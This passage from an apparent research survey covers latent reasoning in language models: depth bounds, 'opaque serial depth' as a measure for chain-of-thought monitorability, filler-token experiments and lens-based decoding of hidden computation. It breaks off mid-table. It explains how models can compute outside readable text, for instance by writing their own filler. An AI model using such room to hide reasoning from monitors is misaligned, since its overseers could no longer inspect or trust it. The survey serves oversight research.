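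This argument allows a separately designed model for every input length. If a simple procedure has to generate all the models, London and Kanade prove a gap between models with and without pauses only for a fixed number of layers and far more pauses, up to 2^((log n)^c). For 1,024 tokens and c = 2, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. They also show that, at logarithmic precision, models with pauses can compute exactly the functions in TC0. They can't prove that models without pauses are weaker at this precision, because too little is known about the limits of threshold circuits.

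They also prove that pauses cannot replace layers in general. At constant precision, for any number of layers, there is a larger number that lets a model solve more problems, even when the shallower and deeper models both get polynomially many pauses.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) finds that once a model has padding, precision and depth are the only architectural details that affect which classes of problems it can solve. Models with softmax attention can solve the same classes as those with idealised attention, and narrow models the same classes as wide ones, provided that each position has enough bits to identify it. The result also assumes that the designer can make attention sharper for longer inputs.

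The table combines these results. In its last two columns, n is the input length, and padding means polynomially many filler or pause tokens.

| Model | Constant precision | Logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed layers, no padding | Less than AC0 | Within TC0 |
| Fixed layers, padding | AC0 | TC0 |
| Layers looped about (log n)^d times, padding | AC^d | TC^d |
| Polynomially many written tokens | P | P |

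AC^d and TC^d circuits are like AC^0 and TC^0 circuits, but with about (log n)^d layers. Looping therefore adds depth, which padding can't do. For an input of 1,024 tokens, log₂ n is 10, so in this theory a modest number of loops is enough to exceed what a fixed-depth model can compute. If the usual conjectures hold, a model with this many loops is still less powerful than one that writes long chains.

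### Why 246 tokens can fit in 12 layers

Most of the 246-token chain of thought for nine-digit multiplication is parallel work written out in sequence. After training that gradually removed these tokens, GPT-2 Small could do the multiplication without writing out the chain. With only 12 layers, the model could not have done this if each token had been a necessary serial step.

For 12 × 34, a model can first compute a sum for each column:

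- ones: 2 × 4 = 8
- tens: 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10
- hundreds: 1 × 3 = 3

None of these sums depends on another. The next step is carrying. The amount carried into the hundreds is the whole part of (8 + 10 × 10)/100, which is 1, so the hundreds digit is 4. The tens digit is 0 and the ones digit is 8, which gives 408. The model can compute each carry directly from the sums of the lower columns, without working out the previous carry first.

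Multiplying two nine-digit numbers involves 81 digit products and 17 columns, but the calculation has the same form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1984 result that circuits built from simple logic gates can multiply in depth proportional to the logarithm of the number of digits. Circuits with threshold gates need only a fixed depth.

This changes how to interpret some earlier experiments. When GPT-2 Small failed at five-digit multiplication with distilled hidden states, Deng and colleagues suspected that it had too few layers. But the same 12-layer model later succeeded at nine digits when the chain-of-thought steps were removed gradually during training. Depth alone is also unlikely to explain its failure at eleven digits, since adding eleven partial products in pairs takes four rounds, as many as adding nine. The training method and the model's width are more plausible limits.

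### A proof that training can find the parallel version

A parallel solution is useful only if training can find it. Huang and colleagues prove that training can find one for hidden parity, where the answer depends on k unknown bits out of n. They write each bit as 1 or −1, so the parity is the product of the k bits. With k = 16, their tree of 15 written steps has four levels, and the trained model performs all 15 steps in four layers.

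Each layer multiplies pairs of values, where each value is 1 or −1. Attention averages the two values, which gives 0 if they differ and 1 or −1 if they are the same. A fixed function φ then turns 0 into −1 and turns both 1 and −1 into 1, so the result is the product of the pair.

The hard part is finding the right pairs. Attention is uniform at the start, and the correct pair produces a weak signal in the gradient, of order 1/n². With slightly more than n² new examples at each stage, the noise is smaller than this signal. One large update then moves the layer's attention onto the correct pair. The curriculum removes that level of written steps, and the next layer learns from the values the trained layer computes.

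The final error shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. In an experiment with a four-layer model, k = 16 and n = 30, the loss jumped each time a level was removed and then returned to nearly zero, and accuracy without written steps reached 100%. In each layer, attention settled on the two values that the tree required.

The proof relies on restricting attention to lower levels of the tree, assigning each layer to one level with preset gates, and rounding every attention weight to a whole number after each update. Rounding keeps trained layers from drifting while later ones learn. The proof therefore shows that gradient training can turn written steps into layers when the model's designers already know which steps belong together, but it does not cover ordinary language models.

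Tsilivis and colleagues needed only one layer for hidden parity because their fixed function can compute whether a whole sum is odd. Huang and colleagues used log₂ k layers because theirs can only multiply two values. We can therefore infer little about serial depth from the number of layers without knowing what each layer can do.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid this problem by representing a model's whole computation as a circuit of small operations. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a simple function to one number. They then mark the points that people can read, such as written tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between readable points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the model.

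The size limit matters because a giant table of every possible input and its answer would make any computation look shallow. Even with the limit, finding the shallowest circuit is too hard, so published figures are upper bounds. Much of the depth comes from adding long lists of numbers. Each gate takes two numbers at a time, so summing 1,024 numbers takes ten rounds.

For a transformer with L layers, hidden states of D numbers and T tokens, the depth grows in proportion to L(log T + log D). Worked out by hand at maximum text length, the bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 at 1 billion parameters to 11,662 at 27 billion. The formula for the smallest is

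4,370 + 8 log₂ T.

Doubling the length of its input with dots therefore adds 8 to a depth of more than 4,000.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes bounds automatically. Its bounds are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand. The program gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, although the two models use a similar number of parameters per token. A developer can therefore make a model much larger without making it much deeper.

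Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research define a more specific version, NLS depth, which allows a gate to be any function of two 32-bit values and sets the maximum at 10²⁶ gates. For tokens to count as readable, the model must have learned to produce them from human-understandable data, its vocabulary must not include new tokens that lack human-understandable meanings, and developers must not retrain it to use the tokens as a code for something else. A chain of thought that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts as readable, so a low NLS depth does not guarantee that people can follow the text.

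For a standard transformer with hidden dimension d and sequence length S, they estimate

NLS depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

The brackets mean rounding up. The table applies this formula and their rules to a 12-layer model with hidden states of 768 numbers and a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

| Between the question and the answer | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 804 |
| Nothing, after training to internalize the written steps | 804 |
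| 1,000 dots | 816 |
| 1,000 written tokens | 816 |
| Four loops through all the layers | 3,216 |
| Six latent tokens | 4,824 |
| 1,000 latent tokens | 816,000 |

Written tokens add little to the number of opaque steps because the count restarts at every readable token. Gradually removing the chain of thought adds none because it changes the model's weights and not its architecture. The same is true of any distillation that leaves the model to answer in a single pass. CODI's six latent tokens, however, make the opaque path about six times longer. The abstract tokens in *Thinking Without Words* also count as opaque steps, since people can't read them.

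Even dots would add depth in a looped model that shares its KV cache between loops. In an ordinary looped model, a position's first loop can use only what earlier positions computed on their first loop. With a shared cache, it can use what they computed on their last loop. Each token can then build on the final result of the one before it, and Sheffield and colleagues note that depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A row of 1,000 dots could carry out a long serial calculation this way.

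### How deep current models are

Sheffield and colleagues calculate an NLS depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half of Google DeepMind's figure for the same model. The Sheffield figure is lower because it assumes gates that can do more at once, so figures from the two versions are not comparable.

No open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly. Across open models, it rises roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. Sheffield and colleagues combine this relationship with the roughly fivefold annual growth in training compute to project that depth will rise 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Switching to latent tokens could increase it far more in a single step.

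Two recent models stand out for their depth. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, most of it comes from a repeated normalisation that contributes about 100 operations, twice in each of 61 layers, for a total of about 12,200. Each normalisation handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't do any real reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider its large contribution a flaw in their measure. Kimi-K3's extra depth comes from replacing some standard attention with a mechanism that passes a hidden state along the text. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, although less so than the same depth from extra layers.

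The depths of closed models are not public. Fortune (2026) described reports that OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth, also called looped layers, and reported that the company's researchers said they had limited the looping. OpenAI has stated that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would leave much less room for hidden serial work than a long row of latent tokens, but Sheffield and colleagues estimate that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models.

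### What the theory leaves undecided

Proofs about TC0 concern inputs that grow without limit. Any task with a maximum input length is in TC0, because a large enough table could hold every answer. Knowing that such a task is in TC0 therefore can't settle whether a model with 100 layers could hide a plan of 50 steps. A count like the one for the spare keys comes closer, but it requires knowing the best method for the task, which nobody knows for most kinds of reasoning.

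The precision results have the same limitation. A constant-precision model cannot compute parity for inputs of every length, because parity is outside AC0. But this limit may not matter for a model with 16-bit numbers and 300 input bits, because a count of up to 300 fits in nine bits.

In London and Kanade's experiments, two-layer models had enough capacity to compute parity with pauses, but never beat chance when trained on the final answer alone. They learned only when training also gave the correct threshold value, t_j, at each pause. Without pauses, accuracy had fallen to chance by 100 bits. Letting every position see the whole input kept it nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and pauses did better still. So part of the benefit of pauses may be that they come after the input and can read all of it.

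The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes relating such proofs to trained models as a central challenge. Opaque serial depth avoids the problem of infinite inputs, but it is an upper limit on serial computation, and a model may use very little of it for reasoning. This depth is also measured in additions and multiplications, and nobody has established how many of these make up one step of a plan.

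Early evidence suggests that a model's depth alone is a poor predictor of what it can do without written reasoning. MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, tested OpenAI models with written reasoning switched off. Astra completed tasks about seven times as long as GPT-4 could at the same 50% success rate, a much larger gap than OpenAI's figure for the difference in their depths. Better training could explain this, since a model can learn to make more use of the same layers. OpenAI's way of counting depth may also leave out some of the hidden computation.

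## Filler-token gains in models never trained for them

In theory, filler tokens can help a model with work that splits into parallel parts. The first tests on commercial models suggested that models don't use them without special training, but by the end of 2025 the strongest ones did.

### The null results of 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used filler tokens in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to investigate why written reasoning improves a model's answers. A model that writes 100 tokens of reasoning also gets 100 more positions to compute in. If the extra positions were enough to produce the gain, the model might be doing its reasoning in the hidden states, and the text could be a poor guide to it. They replaced the chain of thought with a row of "..." tokens, varying its length in steps of five tokens from zero to the length of the longest chain they had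 collected. The dots did not reproduce the benefit of the written steps, and they concluded that extra computation alone did not seem to explain it.

In a smaller set of experiments at Redwood Research, also in 2023, models wrote filler themselves before answering, for example by counting or reciting the alphabet. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing. GPT-4 gained about 10 percentage points on GSM8K with two prompts, but showed only a weak gain on addition and none on number sequences. It showed no clear trend on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task that should have suited filler because a model can test many possible divisors in parallel. The GSM8K result was hard to interpret because GPT-4's training had included problems from that benchmark.

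### Counting to 300 before answering

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research returned to the question with newer models in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). Greenblatt used two sets of problems. The first contains 3,000 computer-generated expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99, such as

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)),

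where // means division rounded down. The innermost product is −805. Dividing it gives −27, and the remaining steps give 1,836, −1,901 and finally 2,034. Five of the six operations form a chain in which each needs the result of the one before. Only 77 − −56 stands outside it.

The second set has 907 fairly easy competition problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and most of the others from Hungarian high-school contests. One problem is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105). Greenblatt avoided better-known competitions because Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorised their answers. It solved 80% to 90% of their problems without written reasoning, and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones.

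Each prompt began with ten example problems and their answers, and told the model to reply with only a number. In the filler condition, a line after the problem listed the numbers from 1 to 100 or 1 to 300. In the repeat condition, the prompt stated the problem 5 or 10 times. For Claude models, Greenblatt also supplied the start of the reply, "Answer:", so that the answer had to come next.

The table shows the percentage of problems that selected models got right. On the competition problems, filler means counting to 300 and repeats means 5 copies of the problem. On arithmetic, filler means counting to 100 and repeats means 10 copies.

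| Model | Competition: neither | Filler | Repeats | Arithmetic: neither | Filler | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1 | 38.0 | 39.4 | 36.8 | 42.5 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46–47 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
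| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.3 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |

The gains for the Claude Opus models are very unlikely to be due to chance. Greenblatt compared each model with itself on the same problems, which makes small differences easier to detect, and the p-value for Opus 4.5 on the competition problems was about 4 in 10 million. The kind of filler made little difference. Opus 4.5 scored 50% with repeated dots and 51% with 300 words of "lorem ipsum" dummy text.

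Still, filler helps much less than written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems with 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, and counting to 300 closed only about an eighth of the gap to that score.

Short filler gives most of the benefit. On arithmetic, counting to 30 raised Opus 4.5 from 46.8% to 56.5%, and adding a second copy of the problem helped nearly as much. Very long filler was less useful. With counting to 1,000, Opus 4.5 dropped to 55.5%, and Sonnet 4.5, which had reached 42.5% with counting to 100, dropped to 39.2%. GPT-4.1, which never gained from filler on this test, fell from 15.8% to 11.0%. Accuracy held up better with repeated copies of the problem, and Opus 4.5 did as well with 40 copies as with 5.

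Repeating a problem adds no information, but unlike filler, it lets the model read the opening words again after it has seen the question at the end. The model can then relate those words to the question, which it couldn't do when it first read them. This may be why repeats helped some models, such as GPT-5.2 on arithmetic, that gained little or nothing from filler.

### Which models gain

Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model to show a measurable benefit in Greenblatt's tests. Its score on the competition problems rose from 19.2% to 21.9% with repeats. Greenblatt had no filler results for it.

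To compare gains across models of different strength, Greenblatt converted scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a problem takes a human when the model can solve such problems about half the time. Models that could use repeats gained about 0.4 doublings, which multiplies the time horizon by about 1.3, for example from three minutes to four. This figure is rough because Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take a strong high-school student.

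Greenblatt thinks models become able to use repeats at a fairly sharp threshold of capability, after which the gain stays about the same, while the ability to use filler grows more smoothly and levels off at the same gain. But capability as measured by these tests can't be the only factor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 both solved 20.9% of the competition problems without help, but with repeats Claude rose to 26.1% and GPT-5.1 fell to 20.3%. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also gained nothing from either method on either set, so something about how OpenAI trained these models may matter. Some of the small gains in the lower rows of the table may be due to chance, since Greenblatt made about 70 comparisons and three or four would look significant even if neither method ever worked.

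Filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53.2% to 31.8%, even though repeats raised it to 68.3% and filler helped on competition problems. The drop is probably due to how the score was measured. Developers cannot switch off this model's reasoning, so Greenblatt tried to suppress it through the prompt and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. Some prompts with filler or repeats make Gemini models reason much more often, so the drop may reflect replies marked wrong for including reasoning rather than bad arithmetic. A result from Baherwani and colleagues fits this explanation. When they added counting filler to the same kind of arithmetic problems, the related Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 51.0% to 61.7%.

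### Chains of facts

Arithmetic is a narrow test, and Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) followed it with questions that require a model to recall one fact and use it to find another. A two-hop question might ask which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered a three-hop question asking for the birth year of the best actor Oscar winner for a film released in the year 1900 plus Michael Faraday's age at death. Faraday died at 75, Jack Nicholson won for a 1975 film, and Nicholson was born in 1937.

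These questions are hard to answer by guessing or memorisation. The facts in each chain are largely unrelated, so a model is unlikely to have seen them combined in training. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

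Counting to 300 nearly doubled Gemini's score on three-hop questions and Opus 4's score on two-hop questions. Gemini's scores may be too high, because the company relaying its replies might have left out some of its reasoning. Greenblatt puts the chance of a large overestimate from this at a bit under 10%. Limiting replies to 20 tokens left little room for unseen written reasoning, and lifting the limit did not change the scores much.

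On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance, but a limit on serial steps doesn't seem to be the main reason. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables listing all the facts it might need, so that each hop became a search in the prompt. With repeats, the model then got every two- and three-hop question right and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Its layers can evidently perform four lookups, and the harder part seems to be recalling facts from its own memory quickly enough. Opus 4 also did much better on two-hop questions built from better-known facts, at 52% instead of 31%, though Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse on those.

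Filler can have a large effect on a single question. In January 2023, Leo Gao asked on a prediction market whether a language model would be able by 2026 to name, without written reasoning, the element whose atomic number is the age at which Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead (76 + 6 = 82). Gemini 3 Pro got this right 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 got it wrong on all 128 attempts.

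If filler mainly adds width, it should help most when a model has to recall several facts in parallel. Greenblatt tested this with sums of up to ten facts, such as the age at which Lord Byron died plus the atomic number of silicon. Filler helped substantially, and models did better at adding several facts than at following a chain of the same length, though the gap was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. The models' answers were often close but not exact. With six facts to add, Gemini 3 Pro was within 10 of the right total 75% of the time, although a typical total was 288.

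### Gains in open-weight models

Claude and Gemini are closed models, so outsiders can't rule out that their developers trained them on something like filler. *Reading Between the Dots*, by Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, reports gains in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Their prompts included five examples that also contained filler, and they tried dots, counting and the alphabet at several lengths. The table gives accuracy without and with filler.

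| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – | – |
| Two facts added | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| A letter in a recalled name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, India | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | – |
| System of equations | See below | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

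The largest gains came on the equations, which require no outside knowledge. One prompt defines several made-up variables, among them bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, and asks for 2cad − 29. The model has to find the relevant definitions among the irrelevant ones and work through 100, 79, 158 and 129. Every length of filler gave DeepSeek V3 a significant gain on this task. (Kimi K2's version had slightly easier numbers, because it did so poorly on the original.)

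Counting filler turned DeepSeek V3's wrong answers into right ones on 135 of the 1,500 two-fact questions (9%). Since the net gain was small, the filler must also have turned many right answers into wrong ones.

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Scrambling the numbers or letters made them less effective, and DeepSeek V3 scored about 10 points lower on the one-fact task. Brauer and colleagues infer that the filler's content matters little as long as it doesn't disrupt the model. The effect isn't universal even among very large models, since a 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 gained 4 points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

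Kimi K2.5 was trained to reason in writing, but the researchers suppressed that reasoning here. When they asked it not to reason in words and showed it examples, it could also write its own filler, and did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its score on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counted numbers. A model could therefore gain extra room to compute without anyone adding filler to its prompt, although Kimi K2.5 did so here only under instruction.

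Results from self-written filler need careful checking, because a model may write out ordinary reasoning instead on harder problems. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to count before answering, it wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its replies. They discarded those replies, which probably left the easier problems. In the remaining replies, arithmetic accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 61.7% without filler. This 30-point difference is the largest in their study and one of the least trustworthy. With Opus 4.5, they could prevent such reasoning by supplying the start of the answer, and the gain was 11 points, almost the same as Greenblatt had found.

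### Why DeepSeek V3 gained in one study and barely in the other

In Greenblatt's tests, DeepSeek V3 gained only 1.3 points on arithmetic, which chance could easily explain, and 2.2 points on competition problems (p = 0.03). The same model gained 18 points on one-fact addition and 30 points on equations in the work of Brauer and colleagues.

Part of the difference comes from how they chose their questions. For one-fact addition, they first asked the model for each fact by itself and dropped any it got right less than three times out of four. In the remaining failures, the model knew the fact but could not combine it with the other number in time, so extra positions should help. Greenblatt's problems had no such filter. If a model can't reliably do one of the divisions in a long expression, more positions may not help it get the answer right.

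The filter can't explain the equation results, though, since the equations involve no recalled facts. The type of task seems to matter more. The best evidence for this comes from Baherwani and colleagues, who tested 13 models on arithmetic expressions like Greenblatt's and on multiplying two four-digit numbers, with the same counting filler for both.

| Model | Arithmetic: no filler | Filler | Multiplication: no filler | Filler |
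|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | 12.6% | 31.5% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |

The four open-weight models in the table gained on multiplication but not on the expressions. Most of the work in multiplication can be done in parallel, while most operations in a long expression need the results of earlier ones. A later DeepSeek model shows, within one study, the same pattern that had looked like a conflict between two studies.

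This doesn't explain why Claude also gains on the expressions. Perhaps it already fits more of the chain into its layers, so extra positions can help with the multiplications and divisions within it. Greenblatt makes the related point that filler can still help a model with very serial problems, even though it can't remove a limit set by the number of layers. Low starting accuracy alone doesn't explain why some models fail to gain. DeepSeek V3.2 started from a higher score on the expressions than Sonnet 4.5 and gained nothing, while GLM-4.7 gained on multiplication from a score of only 31.5%.

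### Whether filler only changes how the model reads the prompt

A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested another explanation for the gains. Language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so a line of numbers with a note about "extra space to process the problem" may merely signal that the prompter expects a correct answer. In that case, the model's accuracy would improve even though it didn't use the extra positions.

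Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5 with the competition problems, where the score without filler was 45.2%:

- With filler and the usual note, the model scored 51.1%.
- With filler and no note, it scored 50.4%.
- With a note that called the numbers "distractor tokens", it scored 51.1%.
- With the usual note but no filler, it scored 45.8%.

The gain appeared when, and only when, the numbers were present, regardless of what the note said about them. This rules out the note as a cause, though the numbers themselves could still be a cue.

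Moving the filler before the question tests that possibility. Any cue the tokens carry should still work there, but their positions can't attend to a question that comes later. Baherwani and colleagues tried this on Opus 4.5, using the repeated word "pause" as filler. On multiplication, accuracy rose from 71.8% without filler to 80.7% with filler after the question, but only to 73.4% with filler before it. On the arithmetic expressions, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 52.5% with filler after the question and fell slightly, to 44.2%, with filler before it. Brauer and colleagues found no gain on their tasks from filler placed before the question. The cue explanation looks wrong for these models and tasks.

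In some models, filler tokens may help partly for reasons other than extra computation on the question. On multiplication without examples, filler made of counting raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to anything earlier in the prompt, and the gain remained. Those positions had no access to the question, so the gain must have another source, perhaps a change in how later positions spread their attention. In another Qwen model, Qwen3.5-397B, filler made of words lowered accuracy. Lists of animals or fruits cut its accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to nearly zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length.

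The same blocking test requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't run it on Claude or Gemini. For those models, the case that the gains come from real computation rests on the evidence from placement and wording, which is good but indirect. In DeepSeek V3, researchers have examined the filler positions directly, and their findings support the view that the model does real computation there.

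It is unclear how sophisticated that computation is. Greenblatt first described it as very basic "meta-cognition", because the model must somehow decide what to work on at each of a series of identical dots. Another reader suggested that the model might simply make several attempts at the problem and benefit from the extra tries. Greenblatt agreed that this was possible and that "meta-cognition" may have been too strong a term. Under either explanation, the model would be doing useful computation that doesn't appear in its text.

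### Beyond arithmetic and recall

The evidence so far extends only a little beyond these two skills. Greenblatt's competition problems include geometry, counting and algebra, and filler helped on problems where a person would find the arithmetic the easy part. But a model can have the right idea and still get the arithmetic wrong, so better arithmetic could explain the whole gain. Greenblatt's results don't settle whether it does. The letter task adds spelling to recall, and the equations also require keeping track of variables, but both remain close to the original skills.

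The clearest departure is a programming task from Baherwani and colleagues, in which the model reads a short piece of code and counts the different variables that are assigned a value. Qwen3-235B improved with all 17 kinds of filler they tried, from Fibonacci numbers to the names of US states. They could not measure a gain in Opus 4.5 and most of the other models because these got nearly every question right without filler. Counting variables also requires much less than understanding what a program does.

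Greenblatt proposed testing filler on questions a model can answer in one token, such as whether a piece of code is correct or contains a deliberate backdoor. These tests would be more informative about the kind of hidden reasoning that worries safety researchers. Harder tests are also becoming necessary. Baherwani and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 got 99.8% of the arithmetic expressions and 98.5% of the multiplications right without filler, which leaves almost no room for filler to help. They could not supply the start of its answers, so some selection may have inflated these scores.

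## What is found inside the hidden steps

Better scores with filler tokens or after gradual removal of the written steps show that a model computes something useful without writing it down, but not whether it performs the steps a person would have written or whether an outsider could read those steps. Researchers have looked for them in the model's hidden states, mainly with three tools.

### Reading and swapping hidden states

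Normally a model converts only its top hidden state into scores for the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a hidden state from a lower layer:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l)).

Here h_l is the hidden state at layer l, norm rescales it, and W_U is the model's own matrix for turning states into scores. Suppose the task is to add the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). If "74" has the highest score at some layer, the model has probably recalled tungsten's atomic number by that layer.

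The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that a middle layer encodes "74" the same way the top layer does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic correct for this with a "Jacobian lens". They measure how small changes at layer l affect the top-layer states at the same and later positions, and average this over a thousand texts to get a matrix J_l. They then read J_l h_l instead of h_l. Roughly the first third of the layers still gives mostly noise.

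A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a known value, such as 74, from the hidden states. It can find values that the model stores in a different form from its output, but it needs labelled examples.

Lenses and probes can't show whether the model uses the value. To test that, researchers run the model on two questions, a donor and a target, and copy some of the donor's hidden states into the target's run. If the target's answer moves towards the donor's, the copied states affect the answer. With filler tokens, researchers can copy the KV cache at the filler positions, since later positions can access the filler only through that cache.

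### Two facts and their sum

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer and colleagues used every method except the probe on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two models whose scores rise with filler. They first measured attention in DeepSeek V3. Without filler, the position that produces the answer gives at most 15.8% of its attention to the question, and most of the rest goes to the instructions and worked examples. With filler, the question's share at the same layer falls to 3–4%, while the filler gets 13% with 10 dots and 18% with 100. The filler positions attend to the question and to one another. Much of the information that passes directly from question to answer without filler therefore seems to go through the dots when they are present.

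When DeepSeek V3 adds two numerical facts with ten filler dots, the logit lens shows the first number at the first few dots and the second at later ones. If the model gets the answer right, the sum appears in the top layers just before the answer. Without filler, the sum still appears at the answer position, but the two numbers are faint and overlap.

When the model answers wrongly, its hidden steps usually still contain both facts, 74 and 6, but not their sum, which means it recalled the numbers and failed to add them. A reader couldn't tell this from the output, because a wrong total looks the same whether the model misremembered a fact or added badly.

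The researchers ran these tests on compressed copies of the models. For DeepSeek V3, they repeated the two-fact analysis at the original precision, and separately with a Jacobian lens, and got nearly the same results.

### A single pass spread over the dots

The order in which values appear helps show what kind of computation this is. Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 on the systems of equations under three conditions, with 500 problems in each. In the example from the previous section, the model starts from 50 and has to compute 100, 79 and 158 to reach 129.

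- Without filler, these values appear at the answer position, the early ones in lower layers and the answer in higher ones.
- With 25 dots, they appear in the same order from lower to higher layers, but spread across the dots.
- With written reasoning, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it.

The researchers conclude that computation over filler tokens looks more like the model's ordinary single pass, spread over more positions, than like a written derivation. This fits the architecture, since steps that depend on one another must follow the order of the layers. The two facts in the addition task can appear from left to right because neither depends on the other.

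This comparison relies on averaged pictures from one task, and the researchers do not claim that the two algorithms differ. Still, it provides no evidence that the model uses the dots as a hidden scratchpad, filling it in step by step.

### Transplanting the filler

For the transplants, the researchers paired 500 questions that add the same number to different facts. One question might ask for the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and its partner for another fact plus 93. They replaced the cached filler of one question, the target, with that of its partner, the donor, and left the target question itself unchanged. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's possible outputs for the target. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of cases, or 22% when it had originally answered the donor question correctly and the target question wrongly.

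Values that the model computes rather than recalls also carry over in a transplant. In 409 pairs of equation problems, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, usually to a wrong answer other than the donor's. The model gave the donor's answer in only 6% of all cases.

Another test used two-fact questions with 50 dots, where the donor and target differed in only one fact. Transplanting all the filler moved the donor's answer up by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the lens most often found that fact moved it up by 65 places, while transplanting the other 41 positions moved it up by only 12 places. This is good evidence that the lens finds values the model uses.

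The low rate of complete swaps suggests that the answer does not depend only on the filler. The target's question is in the cache, so the model can still read the original fact directly at the answer position.

### Decoding without knowing what to look for

These maps require a researcher to know the right values in advance. An auditor usually would not, so Brauer and colleagues built a decoder that works from the hidden states alone:

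1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers.
2. Subtract each token's average probability across all examples, which removes tokens that appear whatever the question is.
3. Add up the remaining scores across layers and positions, and keep the top 50 tokens.
4. Give this list, without the question or answer, to a language-model judge, which guesses what numbers or concepts the model was working with.

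The table gives the percentage of correctly answered questions for which the decoder recovered the hidden values. For two-fact questions, the decoder had to recover both facts. The first results column counts values that were already among the top two tokens of the relevant kind (numbers or words), and the other columns count values that were among the judge's top two guesses.

| Task | Model | No judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
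|---|---|---|---|---|
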